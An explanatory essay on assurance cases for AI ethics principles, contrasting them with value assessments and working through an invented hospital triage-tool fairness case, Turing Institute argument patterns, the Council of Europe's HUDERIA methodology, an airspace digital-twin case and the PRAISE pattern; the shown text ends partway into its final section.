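# Assurance arguments for AI principles: evidence for bias mitigation, safety and explainability

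## What an assurance case is and how it differs from a value assessment

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. More recently, researchers have adapted the method to AI, first for safety and then for other aims common in AI guidelines, such as mitigating bias and making outputs explainable.

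A value assessment is a deliberation, usually with the people a project would affect, about which values the project touches and whether it is ethically permissible. It is easy to confuse with an assurance case because both end in a document about the project's ethics. But a hospital could carefully and honestly assess the values at stake in new software and still have no evidence that it works as promised, or it could prove to an auditor that the software works even though it should not have bought it.

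*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes assurance as a process in which one party uses structured argument to show another that the available evidence warrants a claim about a system. A developer's private confidence is therefore not assurance until the developer can justify it to someone else. Because the claim rests on the evidence available, later evidence can overturn it.

### Where safety cases came from

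According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. At the time, regulation was shifting from prescribing measures to setting goals. The reasoning was that a regulator can decide how safe a plant has to be, but the firm that runs the plant knows best how to make it that safe, and prescribed measures become outdated where technology changes quickly. Because the firm chooses its own measures, it has to explain to the regulator how they meet the goal, and it does so in the safety case.

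The offshore oil and gas industry adopted the approach after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. High-rise housing followed most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Safety engineers often cite a definition from UK Defence Standard 00-56, which limits the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". An aircraft part that is acceptably safe in one role may not be in another.

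This appeals to people who work on AI, where fixed rules become outdated within months. But the method's record is weaker than its wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work. They also concede that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

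### Values to deliberate about, goals to achieve

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, uses two lists to separate value assessments from assurance cases. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), a workbook for civil servants, begins with four "SUM Values", named for their aim to support, underwrite and motivate responsible projects. Each value addresses a risk. Respect for the dignity of persons addresses the loss of autonomy, and connecting with each other sincerely and openly addresses the loss of human contact and empathy. Care for everyone's wellbeing addresses poor or hazardous results, and protecting justice and the public interest addresses bias and discrimination. Project teams use these values to judge a project's likely impacts and whether it is permissible at all.

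The other list, the SSAFE-D principles, consists of sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. These are intended as practical goals that a project can set and achieve. Safety requires a system to be accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Fairness requires a minimum threshold of bias mitigation and of "discriminatory non-harm". Explainability requires the team to be able to explain and justify both how it ran the project and what the system produced. Each principle has governance actions, which are concrete tasks that leave a record. For fairness, one of them is a Fairness Position Statement, in which the team commits in plain language to the fairness metrics it will use (numbers that compare a model's outputs or errors between groups of people). A log then records who did what and when.

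A practical principle, in this sense, is a goal that a project can set, act on and document. For example, a team can complete an accuracy test and report the result, but caring for the wellbeing of each and all is never finished. Bias appears in both lists, as a reason to hesitate about a project and as a task if the project goes ahead.

Assurance cases and value assessments are less distinct than the layout suggests. The list of achievable goals includes a stakeholder impact assessment as one of the governance actions for sustainability. This is effectively a value assessment, because the team evaluates a project's social effects, in dialogue with the people concerned where appropriate.

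The Alan Turing Institute does not always keep to these terms, and neither do other authors. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), the Institute's guidance for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, presents the same SSAFE-D list as "ethical principles" that serve as starting points for reflection, which is close to the role the workbook gives the SUM Values. Habli and colleagues at the University of York count safety as one ethical principle among several and call fairness and human autonomy "ethical values". Labels are therefore a poor guide to the difference between a value assessment and an assurance case, which depends on whether a team is deliberating about an aim or trying to show that it has met one.

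### A triage tool and the assessment of its values

Burr and Leslie illustrate their method with an invented decision support tool for healthcare. A machine learning model uses an incoming patient's observable symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, and offers guidance to the staff member in charge. Suppose a hospital wants such a tool for its emergency department. When an adult patient arrived, a nurse would see whether the model ranked the patient as low, medium or high risk, and could override the ranking. The model would learn from the hospital's past records. Many of the hospital's patients come from poor districts and do work that damages their health.

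In a value assessment, the project team would meet nurses, doctors and patients from those districts before anyone trained a model, and use the SUM Values to structure the discussion. Under respect, they would ask whether patients could find out why they were waiting and object, and whether nurses would feel free to disagree with the tool's ranking. Under connect, they would ask how the conversation at the front desk would change if a machine had already sorted the patients. Under care, they would consider the most obvious danger, that a patient the tool ranks low collapses in the waiting room. Under protect, they would ask which patients this would be most likely to happen to.

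Burr and Leslie describe "diagnostic access bias", which arises when people differ in how easily they can reach health services. Some people are then missing from the records or have had fewer tests, so the data understate how ill they are. Burr and Leslie also suggest that the team ask whether the model includes variables that measure the relevant social risks, such as working conditions. If it does not, the tool may misjudge the patients who face those risks. A team that discovers this early can still change its plans for collecting data.

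The team also has to consider whether the hospital needs machine learning at all. Scoring systems of this general form are already widely used, and Burr and Leslie note that they can work without it. The team may conclude from the assessment that the tool's purpose is poorly understood or that its risks outweigh its benefits, in which case, they write, the right decision may be to drop the project.

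If the project survives, the discussion also helps pin down what the tool is supposed to achieve. "This decision support tool is fair" is too vague a goal because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness is meant. Burr and Leslie's improved version names the system, the setting and the aim by stating that the use of the tool by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity. "Health equity" still has to be defined. Suppose the group in our hospital settles on something narrower. Its members most fear that the tool will miss seriously ill people from the poorest districts more often than other seriously ill people, and after some argument they agree that a difference of more than five percentage points would be unacceptable.

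### An assurance case for the same tool

After building the tool, the team has to show that it has met that goal. The most common way to lay out the argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A GSN diagram uses arrows to connect goals, strategies, solutions (GSN's term for evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications.

Burr and Leslie reproduce safety engineer Tim Kelly's six-step procedure for filling in such a diagram. The team first writes down the goal claim, the top claim that everything else has to support, and then the context in which it is meant to hold. Next, the team chooses a strategy for dividing the goal claim into smaller ones and gives the basis for that choice. It then works the strategy out into property claims, which are lower claims about the system or about how the team ran the project. Finally,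 it adds evidence, which consists of documented results or records that support the property claims.

An assurance argument also includes a warrant, which is the reason why a piece of evidence supports the claim attached to it. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work shaped this style of argument. GSN does not list the warrant by name among its elements. In Burr and Leslie's toy example, you hear a knocking sound and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door. The sound alone is not enough to support that conclusion. You also need a warrant, such as the fact that you were expecting a friend at that hour.

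Here is a small argument for the triage tool with all of these parts filled in. The figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The tool does not wrongly rank adult patients from the poorest districts as low-risk materially more often than other adult patients. |
| Context | One hospital's emergency department and one version of the model. "Poorest" means the bottom fifth of districts on an official deprivation index. A low ranking is wrong if the patient dies or enters intensive care within 24 hours. "Materially" means by more than five percentage points. |
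| Strategy | Argue first about the data from which the model learned, then about the errors of the finished model. |
| Property claim 1 | Before training, the team looked for illness missing from the records of patients from the poorest districts and corrected the gaps it found. |
| Evidence 1 | The signed report of a panel of emergency doctors and local social care workers, with a log of changes to the dataset. |
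| Warrant 1 | The panel knew the site and had no stake in the result, so it would have noticed serious gaps and reported them. |
| Property claim 2 | On patients new to the model, the difference in wrong low rankings is no more than five points. |
| Evidence 2 | A test report. Of 400 patients from the poorest districts who deteriorated, the tool had ranked 32 low (8%). Of 1,200 others who deteriorated, it had ranked 84 low (7%). |
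| Warrant 2 | The test patients resemble future patients, there were enough of them, and the records of who deteriorated are equally reliable for both groups. |

The argument relies heavily on the second warrant, which has to cover, among other things, whether the samples are large enough. The measured difference is one point, but with samples of this size chance alone could move it by about three points either way. The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from two points in favour of the poorer patients to four points against them, which is within the limit of five. With a tenth as many patients in each group, the margin would be between nine and ten points, and the same one-point difference would be almost no evidence that the true difference is within the limit.

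The reliability of the records is a harder problem. Whether a patient enters intensive care depends partly on a doctor's decision. If doctors at this hospital have been slower to admit people from poor districts, some patients who were deteriorating were recorded as fine, and the test would count the tool's low ranking of them as correct. The property claim could then be false even though the percentages in the report were accurate. A reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them is called a defeater, and it is much easier to find one when somebody has written the warrant down. Burr and Leslie give the example of a team that calls its model's outputs fair because it trained the model under a mathematical fairness constraint, and offers the results of that process as evidence. The team does not address whether the process was reliable or suited to the problem.

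A reviewer could also object that the strategy covers bias from data and model errors but not from nurses, who may override low rankings more readily for some patients than for others. The argument in the table withstands this objection only because its goal claim is about the tool's rankings. To claim that the tool advances health equity, which was Burr and Leslie's wording, the hospital would need two more property claims, one about what nurses do with the rankings and one about what then happens to patients.

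Some claims need no supporting document because they are self-evident or already well established. Readers also differ in how much proof they want, so a colleague may take the team's word where an outside auditor would ask for the document. Researchers publish argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims and links that teams can start from. These patterns now exist for fairness and explainability as well as for safety.

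### How the two methods differ

| | Value assessment | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should we build or use this, and what would it have to achieve? | Has it achieved that, in this setting? |
| Participants | The project team and the people whom the project would affect | The project team as author; regulators, auditors, buyers and affected people as examiners |
| Output | A decision to proceed, change course or stop, and a definition of the goals | An argument with its evidence attached |
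| What would show it to be wrong | A group that nobody consulted, a harm that nobody foresaw, an alternative that nobody considered | False or outdated evidence, a warrant that fails, property claims that do not add up to the goal claim |

The last row matters most in practice, because checking either the assurance case or the value assessment will not reveal an error in the other. The limit of five percentage points came from the value assessment. If patients in the poorest districts said that nobody had asked them and that five points is far too many, they would not be identifying a mistake in the assurance case. Every figure in it would still be correct, but the hospital would have met the wrong target. Burr and Leslie make a similar point with a power station that runs safely and reliably, in the usual engineering sense, while its pollution harms the environment. They acknowledge that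 "safety" can be broadened to include pollution. But somebody first has to notice that it should be, and a safety case written to an industry's technical standards gives nobody a reason to consider the question.

Conversely, a hospital may consult everyone and choose an excellent goal, then fall short of it because this year's patients no longer resemble last year's. The hospital would need a new test to discover this, because deliberation at the outset could not reveal it.

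An assurance case and a value assessment can involve many of the same people. Burr and Leslie want affected people to help build the assurance case as well as take part in the discussion before it. They also include the choice of goals in the assurance process, which they divide into reflection, action and justification. Documents from a value assessment can also serve as evidence in an assurance case. In their triage example, an equality impact assessment from the start of the project supports two separate claims. Such an assessment is good evidence that the team considered how the tool might affect a group of patients, but poor evidence that the finished tool treats those patients well, because the team wrote it before the tool existed.

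### Both methods in one process: the Council of Europe

The fullest attempt to join the two was *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). A team from the Turing Institute submitted it in September 2021 as a proposal for the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It set out four linked stages. A project team would begin with a preliminary analysis of the risks that arise from the system's context. It would then plan how to involve the people affected, carry out an impact assessment with them covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and finally build an assurance case. In this framework, the first three stages identify and evaluate possible harms, and the assurance case demonstrates what the team has done to prevent them.

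In their example of the handover, a developer has independent experts check the training data during the earlier stages, and the experts agree that the data are accurate, representative and up to date. The developer may now be quite sure of this, but still has to justify that confidence to a regulator or a buyer with a goal, property claims and evidence.

In another example, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A team claims that stakeholders approved a design choice and cites its engagement report, but the team had only sent people the plans, given them a week to object, and counted silence as approval. In the proposal, this is the weakest form of engagement, and whether a reviewer should accept it depends on the circumstances. The example also shows how the two methods can fail together, because a thin value assessment early on becomes weak evidence in the assurance case later.

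The Council of Europe has since adopted a narrower methodology. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) credits the Turing Institute with the original proposal and keeps much of that proposal's first three stages. (HUDERIA is the Council's abbreviation for its risk and impact assessment of AI systems.) The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology in November 2024, and its Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. Resources for the first stage followed on 25 February 2026. The methodology does not include an assurance case among its four elements: context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan.

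HUDERIA is voluntary guidance. Users may apply only parts of it, and they can decide whether to engage stakeholders. It is separate from the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which will bind the states that join it once it takes effect. According to the Council, that requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, in October 2026.

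The adopted text is more pointed than most value assessments in one respect, because it includes a list of "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. They include whether existing technologies and processes would solve the problem better, and whether the impacts would be equitable across the affected groups. For the triage tool, the first question is whether the nurses' current scoring system is good enough. The Council of Europe advises users to return to the zero questions when they draw up the mitigation plan, once they know more.

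A hospital that completed every step of the guidance would have a description of the measures it intends to take, the names of those responsible and a schedule for reviewing the results, but not yet an argument that the measures had worked. Under the guidance, users may cite their sector's own assessments or certifications to strengthen the evidence behind their analysis, and the hospital could attach an assurance case for its triage tool in the same way.

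## The case for a separate argument for each principle

The hospital's assurance case covered only how much more often the triage tool could wrongly rank patients from the poorest districts as low-risk. It did not cover whether nurses could explain a ranking to a patient or whether the tool was safe overall. Burr and Leslie would have the hospital make a separate argument for each of these, with an explicit goal claim and its own supporting claims. The Alan Turing Institute, where both worked, has since built templates and software based on this idea. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, describes much the same method in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Annexe 5* of the guidance lists fairness and bias mitigation, responsibility, safety and performance, and beneficial impact as top-level goals.

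### Why not put everything under safety?

Engineers already know how to write safety cases, so they could save work by treating the other principles as parts of safety. Burr and Leslie discuss one such argument pattern, which Ward and Habli published in 2020. Its goal claim is that a machine learning model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and interpretability matters there because the system has to be safe to operate. Related guidance from the University of York counts interpretability as a safety requirement only where the team can link it to a safety outcome.

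That rule makes sense inside a safety case, but it gives odd results as a complete account of what a hospital owes its patients. Under it, if explanations made no difference to how many people collapsed in the waiting room, the hospital would have no reason to provide any, even though a patient who cannot find out why she is waiting cannot object. Burr and Leslie criticize the safety framing for separating interpretability from informed consent and respect for autonomy, which are reasons to explain a decision whether or not anyone gets hurt.

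Safety evidence can also hide unfairness. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a developer who concludes that a diagnostic tool is safe to deploy because it is right for 98% of patients. Of 100 patients, 98 belong to one group and two to another, and the tool is right for everyone in the first group and wrong for both patients in the second. A defender of safety cases could fairly reply that a competent reviewer would ask whom the tool is safe for. But the reviewer has to think of the question, because the developer's claim does not mention groups. A fairness claim that names the groups is very hard to support with an overall average.

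A team that sets a separate goal for each principle also has to decide what each principle means. Burr and Leslie treat an ethical principle as a reason for acting, which other reasons can outweigh, and they think it gives little guidance until somebody specifies it for a particular project. "Respect for autonomy" requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps assess people with mental illness.

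Separate arguments also help organise the ethics paperwork that AI developers already produce, such as datasheets that describe training data and model cards that summarise a model's performance and intended use. Burr and Leslie call this collection a "disorganised toolbox". When documents are grouped under a goal claim, the team can see what each document is for and which claims have no document behind them. To serve different readers, the ICO suggests giving the person affected by a decision a plain summary of the case, and giving auditors the detailed version and access to commercially sensitive evidence.

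### Building one argument

The hospital might argue for explainability by following Kelly's six steps, which run from the goal claim down to the evidence. The details in this example are invented. The goal claim (step 1) is that nurses who use the tool in the emergency department can explain a patient's ranking to that patient. The hospital then defines "explain" as naming in plain words the measurements that most affected the ranking, and "nurses" as including agency staff on night shifts (step 2). Its strategy (step 3) is to split the argument into what nurses learn from the tool and what patients learn from nurses, because either can fail without the other (step 4). The property claims (step 5) are that the screen shows the measurements that most affected the ranking, that nurses read the screen correctly, and that patients can repeat the reason afterwards. A technical test would supply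 the evidence for the first of these, and user studies for the other two (step 6).

Burr and Leslie want a team to start on the six steps before there is a system, although it could take all six in the week before an audit. They describe the work as a cycle of reflection, action and justification. In reflection, the team chooses its goals and decides which properties of the project and the system would secure them. In action, it does what those properties require. In justification, it gathers the records of what it did and uses them to support its claims. The cycle runs through the whole life of a project, from planning and data collection to training, deployment, monitoring and retirement.

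The timing matters because some choices are hard to reverse. If the hospital decides during planning that nurses must be able to explain rankings, it can choose a simpler type of model, such as a decision tree. If it considers explanation only after training an opaque model, it will probably have to settle for separate software that approximates how the model produces its rankings.

Kelly had already proposed developing a safety argument in three stages, with an outline at the start, a fuller version once the design is known and a final version that includes test results. Burr and Leslie connect the last stage back to the first, because the hospital's patients will change and the public's view of what the hospital owes them may change too. Either change can lead the team to revisit its goals. They admit that a team may be able to write the complete argument only once its claims and evidence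 are in place, which creates a risk of rationalisation after the fact. They answer that starting early exposes faulty links while there is still time to repair them.

The goal claim needs the most careful wording. Burr and Leslie's replacement for "this decision support tool is fair" works as a template with slots for the technological system, the context of use and the normative goal. The team keeps the claim short and attaches a fuller description to each slot. The hospital's goal claim already does this for fairness, so a reader who defines fairness differently has a definite statement to dispute.

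The same template yields different claims for the same principle in different settings. Burr and Leslie note that explainability would mean something different for a tool used in treating consenting adults with cancer than for one used in mental healthcare for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves. Even advocates of the method sometimes write vague claims. Burr and colleagues illustrate a simple assurance case with the goal claim "The AI system is explainable", which names neither an audience nor a setting. It is only a toy example, but a team that copied it would skip the hardest part, which is specifying both.

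### Two patterns for digital mental health

The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* sets out argument patterns for fairness and explainability in digital mental health technologies, which range from wellness apps to decision support for clinicians and headbands that record brain activity. The health service's existing criteria for assessing digital products covered clinical safety, data protection, security and interoperability. According to the Institute, they contained nothing about distributing risks and benefits fairly or explaining outcomes to help people make informed decisions.

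| Goal | Argument | What the team has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Bias mitigation | It looked for biases, assessed them and dealt with them, openly enough for stakeholders to judge whether it covered the ones that concern them. |
| Fairness | Non-exclusion | The design does not shut out people with accessibility needs or leave poorer patients with an inferior service. |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination | Protected groups do not suffer discrimination, the team can justify its choice of fairness metric, and it has considered disadvantages outside equality law, such as poor housing. |
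| Fairness | Equitable impact | The benefits reach people who need them most, respect their autonomy and last. |
| Explainability | Transparency and accountability | Readers can find out who was responsible, why the team included or excluded certain data, who paid and who had a conflict of interest. |
| Explainability | Responsible project governance | Stakeholders helped define the problem, the team has the information needed to interpret the model, and it communicates in an accessible way. |
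| Explainability | Informed and autonomous decision-making | Explanations of results say enough without overwhelming people, who can also challenge the result. |
| Explainability | Sustainable impact | Explanations stay accurate and useful over time. |

In the fairness pattern, the first three arguments mostly concern duties not to harm people. The Institute added the fourth because an app can avoid discriminating against anyone and still help few people or none. It also wanted developers to watch for benefits that fade. A nudge may stop working after some months, and an app that starts out free may later charge people who have come to depend on it.

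The explainability pattern has an extra layer that separates explanations of process, which cover how the team designed and governed the system, from explanations of outcome, which cover why the system produced a particular result. Both patterns add a box for stakeholders to the usual boxes for the system and its context. The Institute interprets "stakeholder" to include people who never use the product.

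*Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* reports that the Alan Turing Institute developed the patterns from stakeholder events it held in 2022. Fairness was an obvious topic after those discussions, but explainability was less so. Participants had talked about transparency, sometimes as a way to hold organisations to account and sometimes as a condition of informed consent, and the Institute chose explainability as a heading broad enough for both. It also drew on its earlier guidance with the ICO and on Ward and Habli's pattern.

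Participants with experience of these technologies cared about who funded them, so the explainability pattern recommends a statement of funding and conflicts of interest. Participants also doubted that developers could define a good outcome in mental health. Most people agree that chronic stress is bad, but recovery means different things to different patients, and an app built around one idea of recovery may benefit only those who share it. Measuring error rates alone would not reveal this problem.

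The explainability pattern is so broad that much of its content, such as funding statements and records of engagement, would not strike a patient as an explanation. A developer could write a long and honest case under this heading that gives little space to the question the patient actually asked. The two patterns also overlap despite their separate goal claims, since autonomy and lasting impact appear in both. A team that uses both patterns will argue some points twice unless it links them.

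### What counts as evidence

Neither pattern prescribes any evidence. The Institute explains that the evidence a claim needs depends on the setting, the type of AI and the audience. It adds that developers and regulators should be free to decide which evidence to use as standards develop, and many of those standards did not yet exist.

This is reasonable, but it leaves the most difficult decision to the party with the strongest interest in a favourable answer. The Alan Turing Institute's later catalogue of techniques helps a little. Its *Technique Evaluation* defines a technique as a method or tool that produces tangible evidence, and its inclusion criteria cover whether the output can credibly support a claim and whether the technique's assumptions are clear. The Institute's *Categories* lists 53 techniques for fairness and 39 for explainability, compared with seven for privacy and three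 for security. A team can use the catalogue to find ways to test a claim, but the team still has to decide which results would be enough.

*E-LENS* (2025) describes a competing approach that gives suppliers more definite tasks. A platform turns the ethical requirements in an assurance case into a questionnaire, which the supplier of the AI system answers with evidence. One of the design constraints for explainability is that the supplier should provide explanations of the model or its outputs. This is much easier than completing an open-ended pattern, but a supplier can meet the constraint with an explanation that no user understands. The Turing Institute warns developers not to use its own patterns as checklists.

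For general tests of evidence, Burr and Leslie turn to the law. They compare an assurance case to a case argued before a judge or jury, where three principles govern which facts count:

- **Relevance.** The evidence has to bear on the claim. A fairness test of last year's triage model is relevant to this year's only if the two are sufficiently alike.
- **Materiality.** The evidence has to be able to affect the outcome. If every reader already accepts that people in poor districts have worse health, ten more studies of the fact add nothing to the hospital's case.
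- **Admissibility.** Some evidence is relevant and material, but the rules exclude it anyway, as courts often exclude hearsay. A ward manager's report that "the nurses say it seems fair" might meet the same fate.

The first two tests carry over well. The third depends on a court with settled rules and the authority to enforce them, which assurance mostly lacks. Burr and Leslie say that whether something counts as evidence depends partly on whether the recipient accepts it as a reason, and they offer no general answer for particular cases. So a hospital's admissibility rules are whatever its auditor, regulator or buyer insists on, and the test excludes nothing if none of them insists on anything.

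Evidence can pass all three tests and still be too weak. Burr and Leslie therefore ask how much each piece of evidence contributes, and then whether the evidence is sufficient at two levels. Each set of evidence must be sufficient to support its property claim, and the property claims together must be sufficient to support the goal claim. The hospital's user studies might show beyond doubt that nurses read the screen correctly, but the wider claim would still fail if nobody had checked what patients understood.

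It remains unsettled how fully a system must meet an ethical goal. British safety engineers can appeal to the rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, and industry norms help determine what is practicable. Burr and Leslie consider it unclear whether or how that approach transfers to ethical goals. Engineers can ask whether one more safeguard is worth its cost, but in the triage case it is less obvious that a hospital may tolerate a known disadvantage for poor patients because removing it would be expensive.

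### A record of effort and proof of a result

Burr and Leslie distinguish claims about the project, such as "We consulted a panel of experts about bias in our data", from claims about the system, such as "The tool misses seriously ill patients equally often in both groups". They want both kinds in an assurance case, and they say that the panel's work may be necessary but cannot establish the goal on its own.

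Evidence about how a system was built is easy to confuse with evidence about the system itself, because project records are so much easier to produce. In one of the ICO's examples, the property claim is that the system is sufficiently robust. The supporting argument is that training included deliberately difficult examples, to imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence shows that this training took place. But a model trained on difficult examples can still be fragile. To support the claim, the developer would have to test the finished model under difficult conditions that were not part of its training.

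The ICO's fairness example has the same gap. It claims that a model's target variable, the thing it learns to predict, does not reflect structural bias, and supports this with arguments about how the team worked and documents that record those activities. A model of risk to children, which Burr and Leslie mention in another context, might use being taken into care within six months of a social worker's visit as a stand-in for being "at risk". The minutes of a long and thoughtful meeting about this choice would show that the team took it seriously, but not that social workers remove children from rich and poor homes by the same standard. Comparing the removal decisions with independent assessments of the same children would be more informative.

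If a team could have done everything in its records and still produced the same system as a team that did none of it, the records are evidence only of effort. A log of corrections to the training data is better evidence than a certificate of attendance at a bias course, because the corrections changed the data, and a test of the finished system is usually better than either.

Records of effort have legitimate uses. Some goals concern the project itself, and good records can directly prove, for example, that affected patients helped to choose the definition of fairness. Records can also support a warrant. A team that relies on a fairness constraint, as in Burr and Leslie's example, can defend its choice by saying that a representative group of stakeholders and experts selected the constraint. The group's deliberations do not improve the model's results, but they explain why anyone should accept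 this measure of fairness over another. Before a system is in use, records may be nearly all the evidence a team has for claims about long-term effects. In an honest case, the team would label them as a reason to expect a good result and say when somebody will measure it.

The approach is most open to abuse at this point, and critics who worry about "ethics washing" have good reason to examine it first. Burr and Leslie reply that a public argument is easier to challenge than a bare statement of principles. They are probably right, as long as someone outside the project reads the argument and knows enough to challenge it.

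### The Turing platform in use

The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built the method into software, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform. According to the Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, it includes an interactive tool for drawing cases, training materials and a public section where teams can share cases and patterns. The Institute's *Project Information* lists a link from the platform to the catalogue of techniques as "Coming Soon".

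Much of the recent work concerns digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical systems that developers can update with data from the originals. DT Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes a joint project with the Institute to adapt the platform for digital twins. A research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation has funded the platform since October 2024. The Institute presented *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (Fickle Heart 2025)* at a workshop in Sheffield in September 2025.

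The most detailed recent example comes from air traffic control. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) presents a case, built with the platform, for a digital twin that simulates UK airspace. The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main provider of air traffic control. It is meant to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. The goal claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses, and six context entries define terms such as "sufficient accuracy" and "intended uses".

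Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four strands that follow the path of the data. The first compares the curated data with the real world, the second compares the twin's replay of past flights with the curated data, and the third compares the twin's predicted flight paths with the replay. The fourth covers the connection to the AI agents. Each strand relies on the one before it, which helps the team find where an error began. For example, the records sometimes list an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would descend too early. The team treats this as a fault in the data rather than in the prediction model, and corrects it by using radar to see when the pilot began to descend.

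Two parts of the case come with worked evidence. In one, the language model GPT-5 writes practice scenarios with a requested number of aircraft, routes and crossings. The team set a pass mark of 100% on its benchmarks because it judged a perfect score both necessary and possible. GPT-5 reached that mark after automatic feedback on its mistakes and came close without feedback. The evidence covers a curated set of prompts, and the team plans to have air traffic controllers judge the results of freer requests. Each language model needs its own property claim, so GPT-5's result could not be used to support a claim about a newer model.

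The other part concerns how well the twin reproduces the natural variation among descending Boeing 737-800s, and it has no pass mark. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions was 0.158. This means that at some point in the descent, the share of simulated aircraft that had finished differed from the real share by about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold because the right one probably depends on the aircraft type and the amount of data, and because the standard industry model makes only a single prediction, so it can't serve as a benchmark for variation. For now they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether their own model is improving. The measurement is careful, but until somebody decides how large a gap is acceptable, "sufficient" in the goal claim has no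 definite meaning for this part of the twin.

Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence still to collect, and do not claim to have assured the twin. They planned a workshop with regulators and other experts for March 2026. The case is therefore a good example of how to lay out a demanding argument, but only weak evidence that the method leads to better systems.

The work involved may limit how far the approach spreads. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* warns that a case can take significant time and organisational capacity, though it suggests lighter versions for some projects. A hospital with a full argument for every principle would have to do this work several times. Burr and colleagues also cite a study by Liberati and colleagues of safety cases in several clinical settings, which found that the cases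 helped staff see risks across a whole system. But skills were scarce, quality varied, and some of the problems the cases revealed were unwelcome to senior managers who might be liable for them. Burr and colleagues caution that the study's results may not apply to fairness cases.

### When principles depend on each other or conflict

The airspace case excludes explainability, safety, security and ethics from its goals. Yet one of its property claims, made in support of another goal, is that the AI agents can explain their plans accurately, because human assessors need to follow those plans to judge the agents.

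Burr and Leslie anticipated this and describe four possible arrangements for fairness and explainability. Explainability can sit beneath fairness, perhaps because fair treatment requires informed consent, or fairness can sit beneath explainability. Both can also be top-level goals that share some lower claims, or each can have an entirely separate case. Burr and Leslie do not rank these arrangements, and they place explainability beneath fairness in their triage example for simplicity.

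That choice is hard to reconcile with their criticism of safety cases. If explanations matter only as a means to fairness, a tool that everyone finds equally hard to understand may need no explanations. Shared lower claims avoid this problem. In the hospital's case, the claim that nurses can question a ranking could support both goals with one body of evidence. If the claim failed, readers would see that the support for both goals had weakened. Fully separate cases are the easiest to read and to divide among specialists, but they are also the most open to the objection that they hide trade-offs.

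Suppose the hospital considers replacing its triage model with a simpler one that nurses find much easier to explain. On the test patients from the previous section, the current model wrongly ranked as low-risk 32 of the 400 seriously ill patients from the poorest districts and 84 of the 1,200 other seriously ill patients. The simpler model misses 40 and 120 respectively, which is 10% of each group. The explainability case improves, and so does the fairness case, because the gap between the groups falls from one percentage point to zero. The safety case still holds if it allows the model to rank up to 12% of seriously ill patients as low-risk. All three cases are then sound, even though the simpler model misses 44 more seriously ill patients than the current one. None of the three has to include an argument that easier explanations justify the additional misses.

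Burr and Leslie offer a partial answer. The team could record its reasons for choosing the simpler model as a justification in each case, and they view principles as reasons that can outweigh one another, which implies that somebody should weigh them. But they leave this weighing to the team's deliberation, and the structure of separate cases doesn't require the team to record the result anywhere. The Institute's catalogue likewise sorts its techniques by goal and has no category for conflicts between goals.

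The case for separate arguments still holds. Without them, the hospital might never have noticed that it was giving up accuracy for explanations, since a single verdict of "acceptable" can hide a trade-off just as thoroughly. But separate arguments lack a place to compare the principles. Burr and colleagues point to one attempt to add this comparison, an argument pattern that brings several principles together under a claim about a system's overall ethical acceptability.

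## The case for one argument about overall ethical acceptability

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), by Porter, Habli and two colleagues at the University of York, presents a pattern called PRAISE, from "principles-based ethics assurance". A PRAISE case has one goal claim, that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Safety, fairness and people's freedom to make their own choices are covered by property claims below it.

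### What separate arguments can miss

Suppose a firm wants to run driverless taxis in a city and shows that passengers will save money, that collisions will be rare enough to satisfy the regulator, and that anyone nearby can stop a malfunctioning vehicle. Separate arguments about benefit, safety and human control would all succeed. But if most passengers are business travellers and most of the remaining risk falls on residents who never use the service, those residents have a complaint that none of the arguments covers. Making the taxis safer would weaken the complaint but not resolve it, because the residents would still be taking a risk for other people's convenience.

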